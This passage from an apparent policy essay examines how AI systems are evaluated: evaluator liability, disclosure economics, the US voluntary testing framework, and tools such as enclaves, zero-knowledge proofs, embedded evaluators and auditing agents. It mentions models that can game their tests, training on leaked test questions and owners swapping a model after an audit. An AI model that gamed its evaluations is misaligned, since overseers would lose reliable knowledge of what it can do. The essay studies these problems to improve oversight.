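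Liability can also make evaluators say less. If Albert is right about the auditors' motives, the missing opinions on Facebook and TikTok are an example. The auditors could still deliver a report and avoid being wrong by reaching no conclusion. A law that makes evaluators liable for mistakes therefore has to limit when they can withhold an opinion, or at least make them show which missing evidence kept them from forming one.

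Holding evaluators liable for every fault they miss would be harsh, since even a careful evaluation misses some. But if they are liable only for carelessness, a court has to judge how careful they were. Laws could make that easier by requiring evaluators to keep working records, such as transcripts, the number of runs, the hours spent and the tests they considered but left out. A court could then compare these records with what a competent evaluator would have done. Some evaluators would produce records just to protect themselves, but 3,000 transcripts are harder to fake than a claim that somebody read them.

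Licensing would let a regulator turn away unqualified evaluators and strike off dishonest ones, but it doesn't help much unless somebody looks for dishonesty, as Gujarat's regulator found. Financial auditing has long had licences and inspections, but Albert notes that a British regulator fined an accounting firm £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years.

A licence could also favour the wrong people. Large accounting firms are good at meeting formal requirements, but a few small organisations and government institutes have most of the skill in elicitation. Big firms could subcontract the technical work to them, but *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) questions whether a subcontractor's negative opinion would appear in the final report. A practical licensing exam, such as one where candidates look for faults planted in a test model,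 would select evaluators better than formal credentials.

### Making it costly to hide

Duties on owners are easier to enforce than duties of care on evaluators, because missing records and refusals of access are relatively easy to notice. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. Auditors had little trouble with this rule, and nearly all their opinions on it were positive. The exception was FTI, which couldn't verify that X had kept the documents.

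A law can require owners to keep training records, logs and a working copy of each important model, and to give evaluators a secure place to use them, but it can't reasonably require a neural network to be readable, since nobody knows how to build a capable one that is. Access to a working copy would have helped after the Hugging Face break-in, when investigators couldn't query the model behind most of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for that, so the law should let owners lock away a dangerous model as long as approved evaluators can still test it.

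Some owners would rather pay a fine than open their systems to inspection. Suppose an owner knows about a fault that would cost it $10 million if an inspector found it, and the fine for refusing inspection is $1 million. The owner will refuse and save $9 million. An adverse presumption removes this advantage. If the owner refuses inspection, the law presumes that the system has the fault, and the owner must prove otherwise or pay the $10 million.

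The EU is about to use this idea in lawsuits over defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the case is so technically complex that the injured person would have excessive difficulty proving it. The company can rebut either presumption. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury or damaged property, so it won't help an evaluator who wants to inspect a model before it has caused harm.

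A regulator could apply presumptions earlier. New York City could presume that Local Law 144 covers any employer using scoring software unless the employer files a signed explanation of why it doesn't. That would remove most of the uncertainty in the 391-employer study. The Commission could treat compliance with any obligation that lacks an audit opinion as unproven, and examine those obligations first.

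Presumptions may also punish honest owners whose systems are naturally hard to inspect. It seems fair to presume the worst about an owner that refuses access it could safely give, or that destroyed records it was required to keep. That presumption is less justified when an owner has given all the access it can and the system is still opaque. A regulator might instead restrict the system to uses where a hidden fault would do little damage.

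### The case against mandates

Critics of compulsory evaluation can cite evidence from both New York and Brussels that it produces paperwork. A bad audit may be worse than none if people trust it. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that presented its bias audit as ensuring that its screening features were free of bias, although the audit's public version didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

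The best reply is that the law made the problems visible. Researchers could not have shown that some audits used random scores if the law had not made employers publish their audits. Voluntary evaluations can be just as poor, and the owner can keep them private. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive that keeps older audits, because some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

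Mandates also cost money and discourage some uses of AI. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using hiring tools because of Local Law 144, even though nobody was enforcing it. That is a loss if the tools were fairer than the people who replaced them, but no law requires employers to publish the biases of their human recruiters. The direct cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers. Even a $5 million evaluation would take only 1% of annual revenue for a developer at the RAISE Act's $500 million threshold, though delay could cost much more.

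The shortage of qualified evaluators is a harder problem. A legal deadline doesn't create experts, and a developer that must meet one may hire whoever is available. New demand does attract new firms, as it did under Local Law 144, but some of the resulting audits were very poor. Illinois has allowed more than a year for the market to grow, and only a few companies build frontier models, so the number of audits should be manageable. The law could still draw experienced people away from government institutes and non-profits, leaving fewer of them to check the auditors' work.

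## What happens when evaluation is optional on both sides?

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI don't require developers to admit outside evaluators, and Illinois's law won't until 2028. Most American developers can therefore still turn evaluators away, and evaluators can refuse to test a system or can test it badly. Kovařík thinks this freedom has a useful side effect.

### The case for self-correction

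Kovařík concedes that the option to evaluate an AI will sometimes be useless or even harmful, but expects that people will mostly avoid using it in those cases. An owner who would lose from an evaluation can keep the source code secret or leave it disorganized. An evaluator who would lose from one can do it in name only, even if the law requires it. So the evaluations that people carry out properly will tend to benefit both sides.

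In the password partnership, for example, easy simulation ruins the deal, but the partner who chose the password has a strong incentive to make simulation difficult.

Many ordinary evaluations fit this pattern. A job interview works because the candidate wants the job. Even a visible camera in a shop can benefit the staff, since an owner who couldn't trust them might not hire them. *The Argument*, a position statement from Kovařík's research programme, applies the idea to AI systems that can game their tests. It predicts that the evaluations that survive will be those that benefit both sides.

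Kovařík allows for two exceptions. The AI may lose if a company evaluates it without its knowledge. Third parties may also lose, either because a company uses an evaluation to look safer than it is ("safety-washing") or because the evaluation helps make an AI better at exploiting them. For example, a retailer and a chatbot maker could both gain from testing which sales pitch gets shoppers to overspend.

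An owner who can block a harmful evaluation can also block a useful one. If Bobble's assistant steals from its customers, an honest inspection would hurt Bobble and help everyone else, so Bobble will do what it can to avoid one. The argument therefore gives us reason to expect few harmful evaluations, but it doesn't show that useful ones will be common. How often owners get away with refusing depends on what outsiders conclude from a refusal.

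### What does silence tell a buyer?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller can't hide poor quality by keeping quiet. Suppose the quality of AI systems is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each owner knows its own system's quality, and buyers pay what they expect a system to be worth. Owners can have their systems tested for free and publish the results, which are always accurate.

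If nobody published, buyers would pay 50 for every system. Any owner whose system was worth more than 50 would then do better to publish. Buyers would realise that the remaining systems were all worth less than 50, and pay only 25 for them. That would give owners of systems worth more than 25 a reason to publish, which would lower the price of the remaining systems to 12.5, and so on until only the owner of the worst system had nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, nobody would need a law to make owners accept evaluation.

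A testing fee stops the process partway. Suppose a test costs 20, and owners test only if their system's quality is above some threshold *t*. Untested systems are then worth *t*/2 on average. An owner at the threshold earns *t* − 20 by testing and *t*/2 by not testing, which are equal when *t* = 40. So only owners of systems worth more than 40 test, and buyers pay 20 for any other system. The owner of a system worth 35 doesn't test, even though buyers undervalue it, because testing would leave the owner with only 15.

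| Cost of a test | Owners who test | Price of an untested system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically all | 0 |
| 5 | Those above 10 | 5 |
| 20 | Those above 40 | 20 |
| 40 | Those above 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | None | 50 |

The owner of a poor system therefore benefits when testing is expensive for everyone, because many owners of decent systems stay silent too.

The example also complicates the claim that people use evaluation where both sides gain. When a test costs 20, an owner with a system worth 60 chooses to test and keeps 40, but would have earned 50 if testing didn't exist. Only owners with systems worth more than 70 are better off than they would be without tests, and the average owner earns 38 instead of 50. Buyers pay what they expect to get, so they break even either way. Owners can therefore feel forced to use an optional test that most of them would prefer didn't exist. Testing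 may still be worthwhile if the prospect of it leads owners to build better systems, which this simple model leaves out.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence is also ambiguous when outsiders don't know whether the seller has anything to disclose. Suppose testing is free again, but half the owners have no test result, for reasons unrelated to quality, and buyers can't tell which half. Owners with results below about 41 will then hide them, and buyers will pay about 41 for a system with no disclosed result. Even if only one owner in ten has no result, owners with results below 24 can still gain by hiding them.

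AI developers normally test their own models, so outsiders can assume that they know something about them. Outsiders can be less sure whether an external evaluation took place. If a launch announcement doesn't mention one, perhaps no outsider tested the model, or perhaps one did and the owner kept the report private. A public register of evaluations would remove this doubt.

Unravelling also requires buyers to understand the results. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two companies that can each offer a reliable or an unreliable AI. The reliable AI costs more to make and responds more slowly. Its maker can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users can interpret it.

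Suppose a user gains 10 from a system's extra reliability and loses 4 from its slower responses. If 30% of users understand the certificate, the average user thinks the reliable system is worth 0.3 × 10 − 4, or −1, compared with its rival. The reliable system looks better on average only if more than 40% understand the certificate. Zhang and colleagues show that both companies may offer the unreliable system even though people would be better off overall if one of them offered the reliable one. The paper doesn't estimate how many real users understand AI evaluations, so it can't show whether this is happening in the market.

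### When other people bear the risk

Even if buyers interpret silence correctly, they protect only themselves. In the trust game with a $7,000 inspection cost, the two sides together gain $41,250 on average compared with no deal, and a bad system gets through in about 1.17% of deals.

Now suppose that each bad system also does $10 million of damage to people outside the deal. The expected damage is about $117,000 per deal, nearly three times what the two parties gain. If inspection were impossible, the evaluator would reject the deal and outsiders would lose nothing. The option to inspect therefore benefits both parties but causes a net loss of about $75,000 per deal once outsiders are counted.

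This arrangement does not correct itself, because neither party pays for the damage to outsiders. That damage exceeds the two parties' joint gain whenever a bad system costs outsiders more than about $3.5 million.

Cheaper inspection makes the owner defect less often. If an inspection costs $1,000, the expected damage falls to about $17,000 and the joint gain rises to $48,750. With $10 million at stake, the deal does more good than harm as long as an inspection costs less than about $2,800.

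The evaluator could also protect outsiders completely by committing to inspect every time. But when an inspection costs $7,000, this commitment is worth only $1,750 per deal to her, compared with $117,000 to the outsiders. She might not make it if keeping it took much trouble. A government acting for the outsiders would therefore have good reason to pay for her inspections or require them. Kovařík makes a similar suggestion and notes that this may be cheaper than rewarding the owner for behaving well.

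All of this assumes that the inspection would find whatever threatens the outsiders. An evaluator protecting her own savings will look for theft from her own account. She could catch every such theft and still approve an assistant that attacks other people's computers.

An evaluation for show is worse, because it can benefit both sides without protecting anybody. Suppose Bobble pays an auditor to certify an assistant after a nominal evaluation, and Alice trusts the assistant because of the certificate. The auditor earns a fee, and Bobble can steal $100,000 from Alice. She will presumably ignore the auditor's next certificate, but that correction comes only after the loss. People outside the deal can't protect themselves even this way, because nobody asked them to rely on the certificate.

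### Which developers let evaluators in?

The main US government evaluator of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Loesel (2026) reports in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part in voluntary pre-release testing since 2024, and that other leading developers joined in May 2026. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models to CAISI.

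Meta and the Chinese developers aren't among Taft's examples, but that doesn't prove they refused. If a company publishes a model's weights, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does, outsiders can test the model without asking permission. But they can only do so after the release, when it is too late for a bad result to prevent it.

The public learned little from some of this testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. AISI, by contrast, has published detailed results for named models, including the failures of its own set-up.

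Private evaluators have less bargaining power than governments. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Some costs do not come from the owner. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder hacking test that would require unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

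#### The safety indexes

An index can discourage companies from staying silent if it marks them down for what they don't reveal. The best-known one for AI companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Anthropic led in five of the six areas but got only a C+ overall, according to *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

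These grades cover 37 indicators, so they don't rank companies by openness to evaluators. But xAI got an F even though it was one of the companies that had submitted models to CAISI, so letting a government test a model is evidently weak evidence of the quality of a company's other safety work.

The index found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). If unravelling were working well, companies would instead be competing to promise and reveal more. A low grade apparently hurts a company too little to stop it from weakening its commitments.

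A newer, narrower index, launched by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals withstand common tricks. An evaluator can run tests like these with ordinary access to a released model, so the owner can't easily block them. But they don't show what the model can do without its safeguards, or whether the owner let anyone inspect it before release.

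### How voluntary is the American framework?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told officials to design a voluntary testing framework with AI developers. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

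Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In response, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "'voluntary' in name only".

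Both companies got their models back on the market fairly quickly. Anthropic's returned on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare), and GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). But the companies could not have known in advance how long the restrictions would last.

The charge of licensing by stealth has support beyond the administration's opponents. Conner works for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Conner also accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have done the same with Mythos.

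Much of the criticism concerns how the government acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had acted against Anthropic without a formal testing process or an agreed danger threshold. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that export law did not fit the action well. The Commerce Department had rescinded the most obvious legal basis, a rule that listed model weights as a controlled item, in May 2025.

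#### What the threat does to the owner's choice

An owner who thinks that refusing evaluation could get its model banned isn't very free to refuse. In that respect, the export controls probably made the framework more effective, since other developers could see what might happen to them. Yet Anthropic had taken part in voluntary testing for about two years and still had to withdraw its models. Other owners could conclude that volunteering doesn't protect them or that refusing would be even more dangerous, and they can't tell which is true without published rules.

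The official benefits of taking part are also uncertain. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about what developers get in return for early access. The Congressional Research Service expects closer cooperation on security, but also more probing questions about how companies design and train their models. It warns that government systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers. The scheme could also miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short.

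#### A secret rulebook

Officials finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for its release, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records totalling 60 pages and would withhold all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

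Some companies have seen more of the government's AI review framework than the public has. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials showed it to large developers and largely left out those who work on open-source models. A small developer that wants to cooperate may therefore not know what the government expects of it.

The government has good reason to keep the hacking test itself secret, since later models could train on published questions and attackers could learn from them. But that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review takes or what happens to a model that does badly. Companies have to plan around these rules, and knowing them wouldn't help a model cheat.

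The secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning much from a developer's behaviour. If a company releases a model without mentioning a government review, the model may have passed, the company may have declined to take part, or the framework may not cover the model. This is Dye's problem again, except that the evaluator creates the ambiguity as well as the owner. Outsiders also can't judge how thorough the government's tests are.

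Some of the work may outlast the dispute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable compulsory regime would need a government test for when a model has become dangerous. Congress could make a test developed under a voluntary scheme part of a compulsory one by adding published rules and a right of appeal.

### Can evaluation do harm by reassuring people?

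Some campaigners for stricter AI laws think outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a test protects nobody unless somebody has to act on a bad result, and that meanwhile the company can advertise that independent experts examined its model.

An honest and useful test can increase the total harm from AI systems if it leads people to use them more. Suppose 10 of 100 systems have a dangerous fault, a test catches five of them, and the owners withdraw those five. If people use the remaining systems as much as before, the harm falls by half. But if the test results persuade people to use those systems three times as much, the five remaining faulty ones will do 50% more harm than all ten did before. People would also benefit more from the systems without the fault, so the test might still be worthwhile.

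The campaigners also object to where the burden of proof falls, and more accurate tests wouldn't answer this objection. An evaluator who looks for dangerous abilities implicitly accepts that the company can go ahead unless somebody finds a problem. The campaigners think that if experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could cause a catastrophe, its developers should have to show that it is safe.

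Evaluators may be in a poor position to make that case themselves. Chan's remark about staying on companies' good side suggests why an evaluator might hesitate to call for a ban on models it hopes to test next year. A report can also reassure people about more than the evaluator tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) distinguishes testing an existing model from forecasting what later models will do, which evaluators can only infer. A legislator who reads that today's model can't help build a weapon may worry less about next year's model, although the report provides little evidence about that one.

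Defenders of evaluation reply that it helped produce binding rules, including the EU's AI Act and the state laws in California and New York. They argue that legislators are reluctant to require tests that nobody knows how to do. Voluntary evaluators develop the methods and train the staff, and a law can then make their work compulsory. American drug regulation also grew in stages, and manufacturers did not have to prove that a new drug works until 1962.

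The reply is plausible, but it is hard to say how much credit evaluators deserve. The EU's Code of Practice and the Illinois law rely on outside evaluators, and both would be difficult to carry out if none existed. But the laws in California and New York don't block a release when an outside evaluation produces a bad result. The drug example supports both sides, since the 1962 reform also followed a public outcry over a disaster.

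Until 2026, the critics could also say that no outside evaluation appeared to have forced a company to delay or restrict a model. GPT-5.6 is a partial counterexample. Hiscott and colleagues write that the government asked for the limited preview to assess the model's abilities. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, which fits the critics' view that evaluations need force behind them.

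*The Argument* accepts that people can ignore an evaluation if nobody enforces anything, but adds that evaluation can make enforcement much cheaper. In its example, a customer who can't inspect an AI has to threaten a punishment that would cost her $100,000 to carry out, while one who can inspect it only has to promise to spend $100 on a test. On this view, a weak test is worth having if it reduces the need for threats, contracts or trust.

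An owner could make false assurance less likely by announcing, before an evaluation starts, which results would delay or stop the release. Readers could then compare the report with the owner's decision. If no result would have changed that decision, they would know not to take much comfort from the fact that an evaluation took place.

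## Can inspection be made cheaper without exposing the owner's secrets?

Owners often refuse access because they fear leaks, and outsiders can't easily tell when that fear is only an excuse. If evaluators could inspect a system without learning its secrets, owners would have less to fear and could no longer use leaks as an excuse to refuse.

Evaluators have secrets too. An owner that sees the test questions can train its model on them, which would make the next score mean little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say a privacy problem exists when one side needs information that the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual when this is true in both directions.

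The owner wants to know that the evaluator isn't copying the model or using it to plan an attack. The easiest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, which exposes the test questions even if the owner doesn't care about them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have recognised emissions tests so precisely without knowing the procedure in detail. An AI owner has an easier job than Volkswagen did, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model on its own computers.

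### Access through an interface

Under structured access, the evaluator sends requests through an interface and the owner's servers run them, so the weights stay on those servers. The interface can return more than the model's answers, such as word probabilities or some of the signals inside the network.

Evaluators already use simple versions of this on frontier models. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) tested it over ten business days through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. But METR ran only a few tests of its own, and most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For an earlier report on the risks of AI agents inside companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see their reasoning.

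An interface needs no special computing, so its main cost is the staff time to build and supervise it. It protects the owner much better than the evaluator, because the evaluator's test questions all pass through the owner's machines. Some owners offer not to store certain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on their "semi-private" questions and withheld the fully private ones.

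### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip that even the computer's operator can't look into. An evaluation inside one could work like this:

1. The owner and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the tests.
2. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, and both sides check it.
3. The owner sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the tests.
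4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the tests and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as a score.

In principle, an enclave lets an evaluator test a model without seeing it and without showing the owner the tests. But a 2024 demonstration revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, though not its weights, and could only run a benchmark. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved had to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them. No one seems to have published the price of putting a frontier model in an enclave, or an evaluation that did so.

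Enclaves also suit benchmarks, which only have to produce a final score, better than searches for unexpected behaviour, where the evaluator wants to read transcripts and decide what to try next. Each transcript that leaves the enclave reveals a little more about the model. Whatever the evaluation, both sides have to trust the chip's maker.

### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. An owner could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular reply, without showing anyone the weights.

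Until recently, this took far too much computation for large models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) demonstrated it on small ones. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (February 2026) still called it infeasible for large ones. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that works on a model with 400 billion weights.

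The owner first publishes a commitment, a small file that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then generate a proof for any reply, and anyone with the commitment can check that the reply came from the model with those weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta:

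| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Generating proofs | About 72 times the computing needed to run the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

If the same overhead applied to the $50 run on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network, proving every step would cost about $3,600. An evaluator could instead ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose an owner secretly uses a different model for 5% of 3,000 replies. An evaluator who waits for all the replies and then demands proofs for a random 60 has about a 95% chance of catching the switch. Those 60 proofs would take about 1.4 times as much computing as the 3,000 replies did.

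This would help with the problem Godinot and colleagues studied, where an owner changes its model after the audit. If the evaluator's report included the commitment, customers could demand proof that they were getting the model that was evaluated. However, a proof doesn't show that the model is safe or hide the questions from the owner. The software is also immature. According to Pogorelec, the FlashProve team won't promise that its paper, formal proofs and running code all describe exactly the same system. No evaluator appears to have used the software on a closed frontier model yet.

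### Secret questions and public methods

Evaluators can protect their tests without cryptography. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions, answers and scoring rules secret while publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

Publishing a test's questions can badly inflate a model's score. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers. If a test is completely secret, however, outsiders cannot tell whether it measures what its makers claim, or whether they shaped it to favour a paying client.

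A test can work when its questions are secret but its design is public. The makers of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, keep current questions confidential but publish the specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST, the US standards institute, tests face recognition software on images that it keeps from the vendors, often even after the evaluation ends.

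But students who take the SAT can remember only a few questions, whereas an AI company can record every question that reaches its servers. Truong and colleagues point out that each time evaluators run a test through an owner's interface, its content could leak into training data. Evaluators can generate new questions quickly for some subjects, but experts spent five months building Zero Energy. Evaluators might therefore save the tests that take longest to build for the models that matter most, or for owners that accept an enclave.

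Hiding the tests from the model's owner can also weaken the evaluation. After METR, then called ARC, audited an early Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the owner could tell evaluators more about the model instead. The evaluators might still waste time rediscovering what the owner already knows, but their work would be more independent. Another option is to let a neutral intermediary see both the model and the tests. This arrangement needs no new technology, but the owner would have to give up some control to somebody it trusts.

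### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the company and see much of what its employees see. They learn its secrets but, if the arrangement works, don't pass them on. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team ongoing access, comparing the idea to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In November, Deutscher (2026), *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, covered further proposals from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay called for legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier developers, require outside testing, and let the government block risky training.

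METR had by then completed a longer stay at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. METR took no payment but used free computing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

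No test of a finished model could have produced that estimate or revealed what METR found in Anthropic's private documents. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic had set a threshold for this kind of acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but says the company had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

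METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and METR could describe what was missing. But readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust, because embedding gave METR much more evidence than it gave anyone trying to check METR's work.

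#### Can an insider stay independent?

Embedding evaluators with the owner makes them more dependent on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on equipment Anthropic supplies. This makes it harder for the team to keep its methods private, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

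The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't make its supervisor leave. The evidence on independence is more mixed. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still let METR's staff in that August. At least in this case, the evaluator didn't lose its access for criticizing the company publicly.

Another concern is whether the embedded evaluators OpenAI chose are independent. One of the four, Goodfire, studies the internals of AI models, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that advises OpenAI, and that OpenAI might buy, is a poor substitute for an independent evaluator.

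Access alone also doesn't give evaluators influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little effect on the company's decisions. It proposes that the company state specific safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or disprove. This would at least make it obvious if the company went ahead after one of its claims had failed.

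### AI agents as auditors

An automated auditing agent is an AI system that investigates another model by questioning it, running experiments and proposing explanations. It mainly saves time for skilled staff. It could also help protect the owner's secrets, because the owner can delete the agent's memory after an audit, while a human evaluator may take what they learned to a rival.

The agents that Anthropic tested in July 2025 weren't reliable enough to replace people. A single agent found the planted problem 13% of the time. If attempts succeeded independently, at least one agent out of ten would find it about 75% of the time. Combining many agents' findings raised the success rate to only 42%, which suggests that agents tended to miss the same things, or that correct explanations got lost among wrong ones. Running more copies of an agent is cheap, but it doesn't fix either problem.

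An evaluator also has to decide whose agent to use. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, relied on one of OpenAI's own models, which created a conflict of interest. An agent from a rival company would avoid that conflict, but the owner would be reluctant to let a rival's model read its secrets. An open-weight model running offline on the owner's premises might avoid both problems, though it would probably be less capable.

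### Who would want these tools?

Each tool lowers a different part of the inspection cost, so the people with most reason to ask for it also differ.

| Tool | What it mainly saves | Who might press for it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Moving and guarding the weights | Regulators |
| Enclaves | The risk of leaks on both sides | Government evaluators with sensitive tests |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Retesting to see whether the model has changed | Customers and insurers |
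| Secret questions, public design | Replacing tests that models have trained on | Buyers who compare models |
| Embedded evaluators | Time spent requesting and reconstructing evidence | Regulators and rivals |
| Auditing agents | Skilled staff time | Evaluators |

Customers have an interest in proofs because a company that resells access to a model could quietly send their requests to a cheaper one. An insurer that priced a policy for one version of a model would also want to know if the owner replaced it. Anthropic lists internal security among the possible uses, so an owner might adopt proofs for its own protection.

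Unless the inspection cost is blocking a deal, owners will probably invest too little in these tools, because in the trust game the evaluator gets the benefit of cheaper inspection. Customers or governments may therefore have to pay for the development. But one reason owners raise the inspection cost is to protect their designs from rivals, and a tool that keeps secrets safe removes that reason.

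Some owners may prefer that privacy tools don't improve. Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access could become suitable under the EU's Code of Practice if these tools can support it. A working enclave would then make it harder for an owner to argue that it can safely offer only black-box access.

Pressure from rivals has had the most visible effect so far. Mowshowitz notes that Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI in response to Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But OpenAI's first agreements gave evaluators less than Altman had promised, so competition seems better at getting companies to make promises than at making them follow through.

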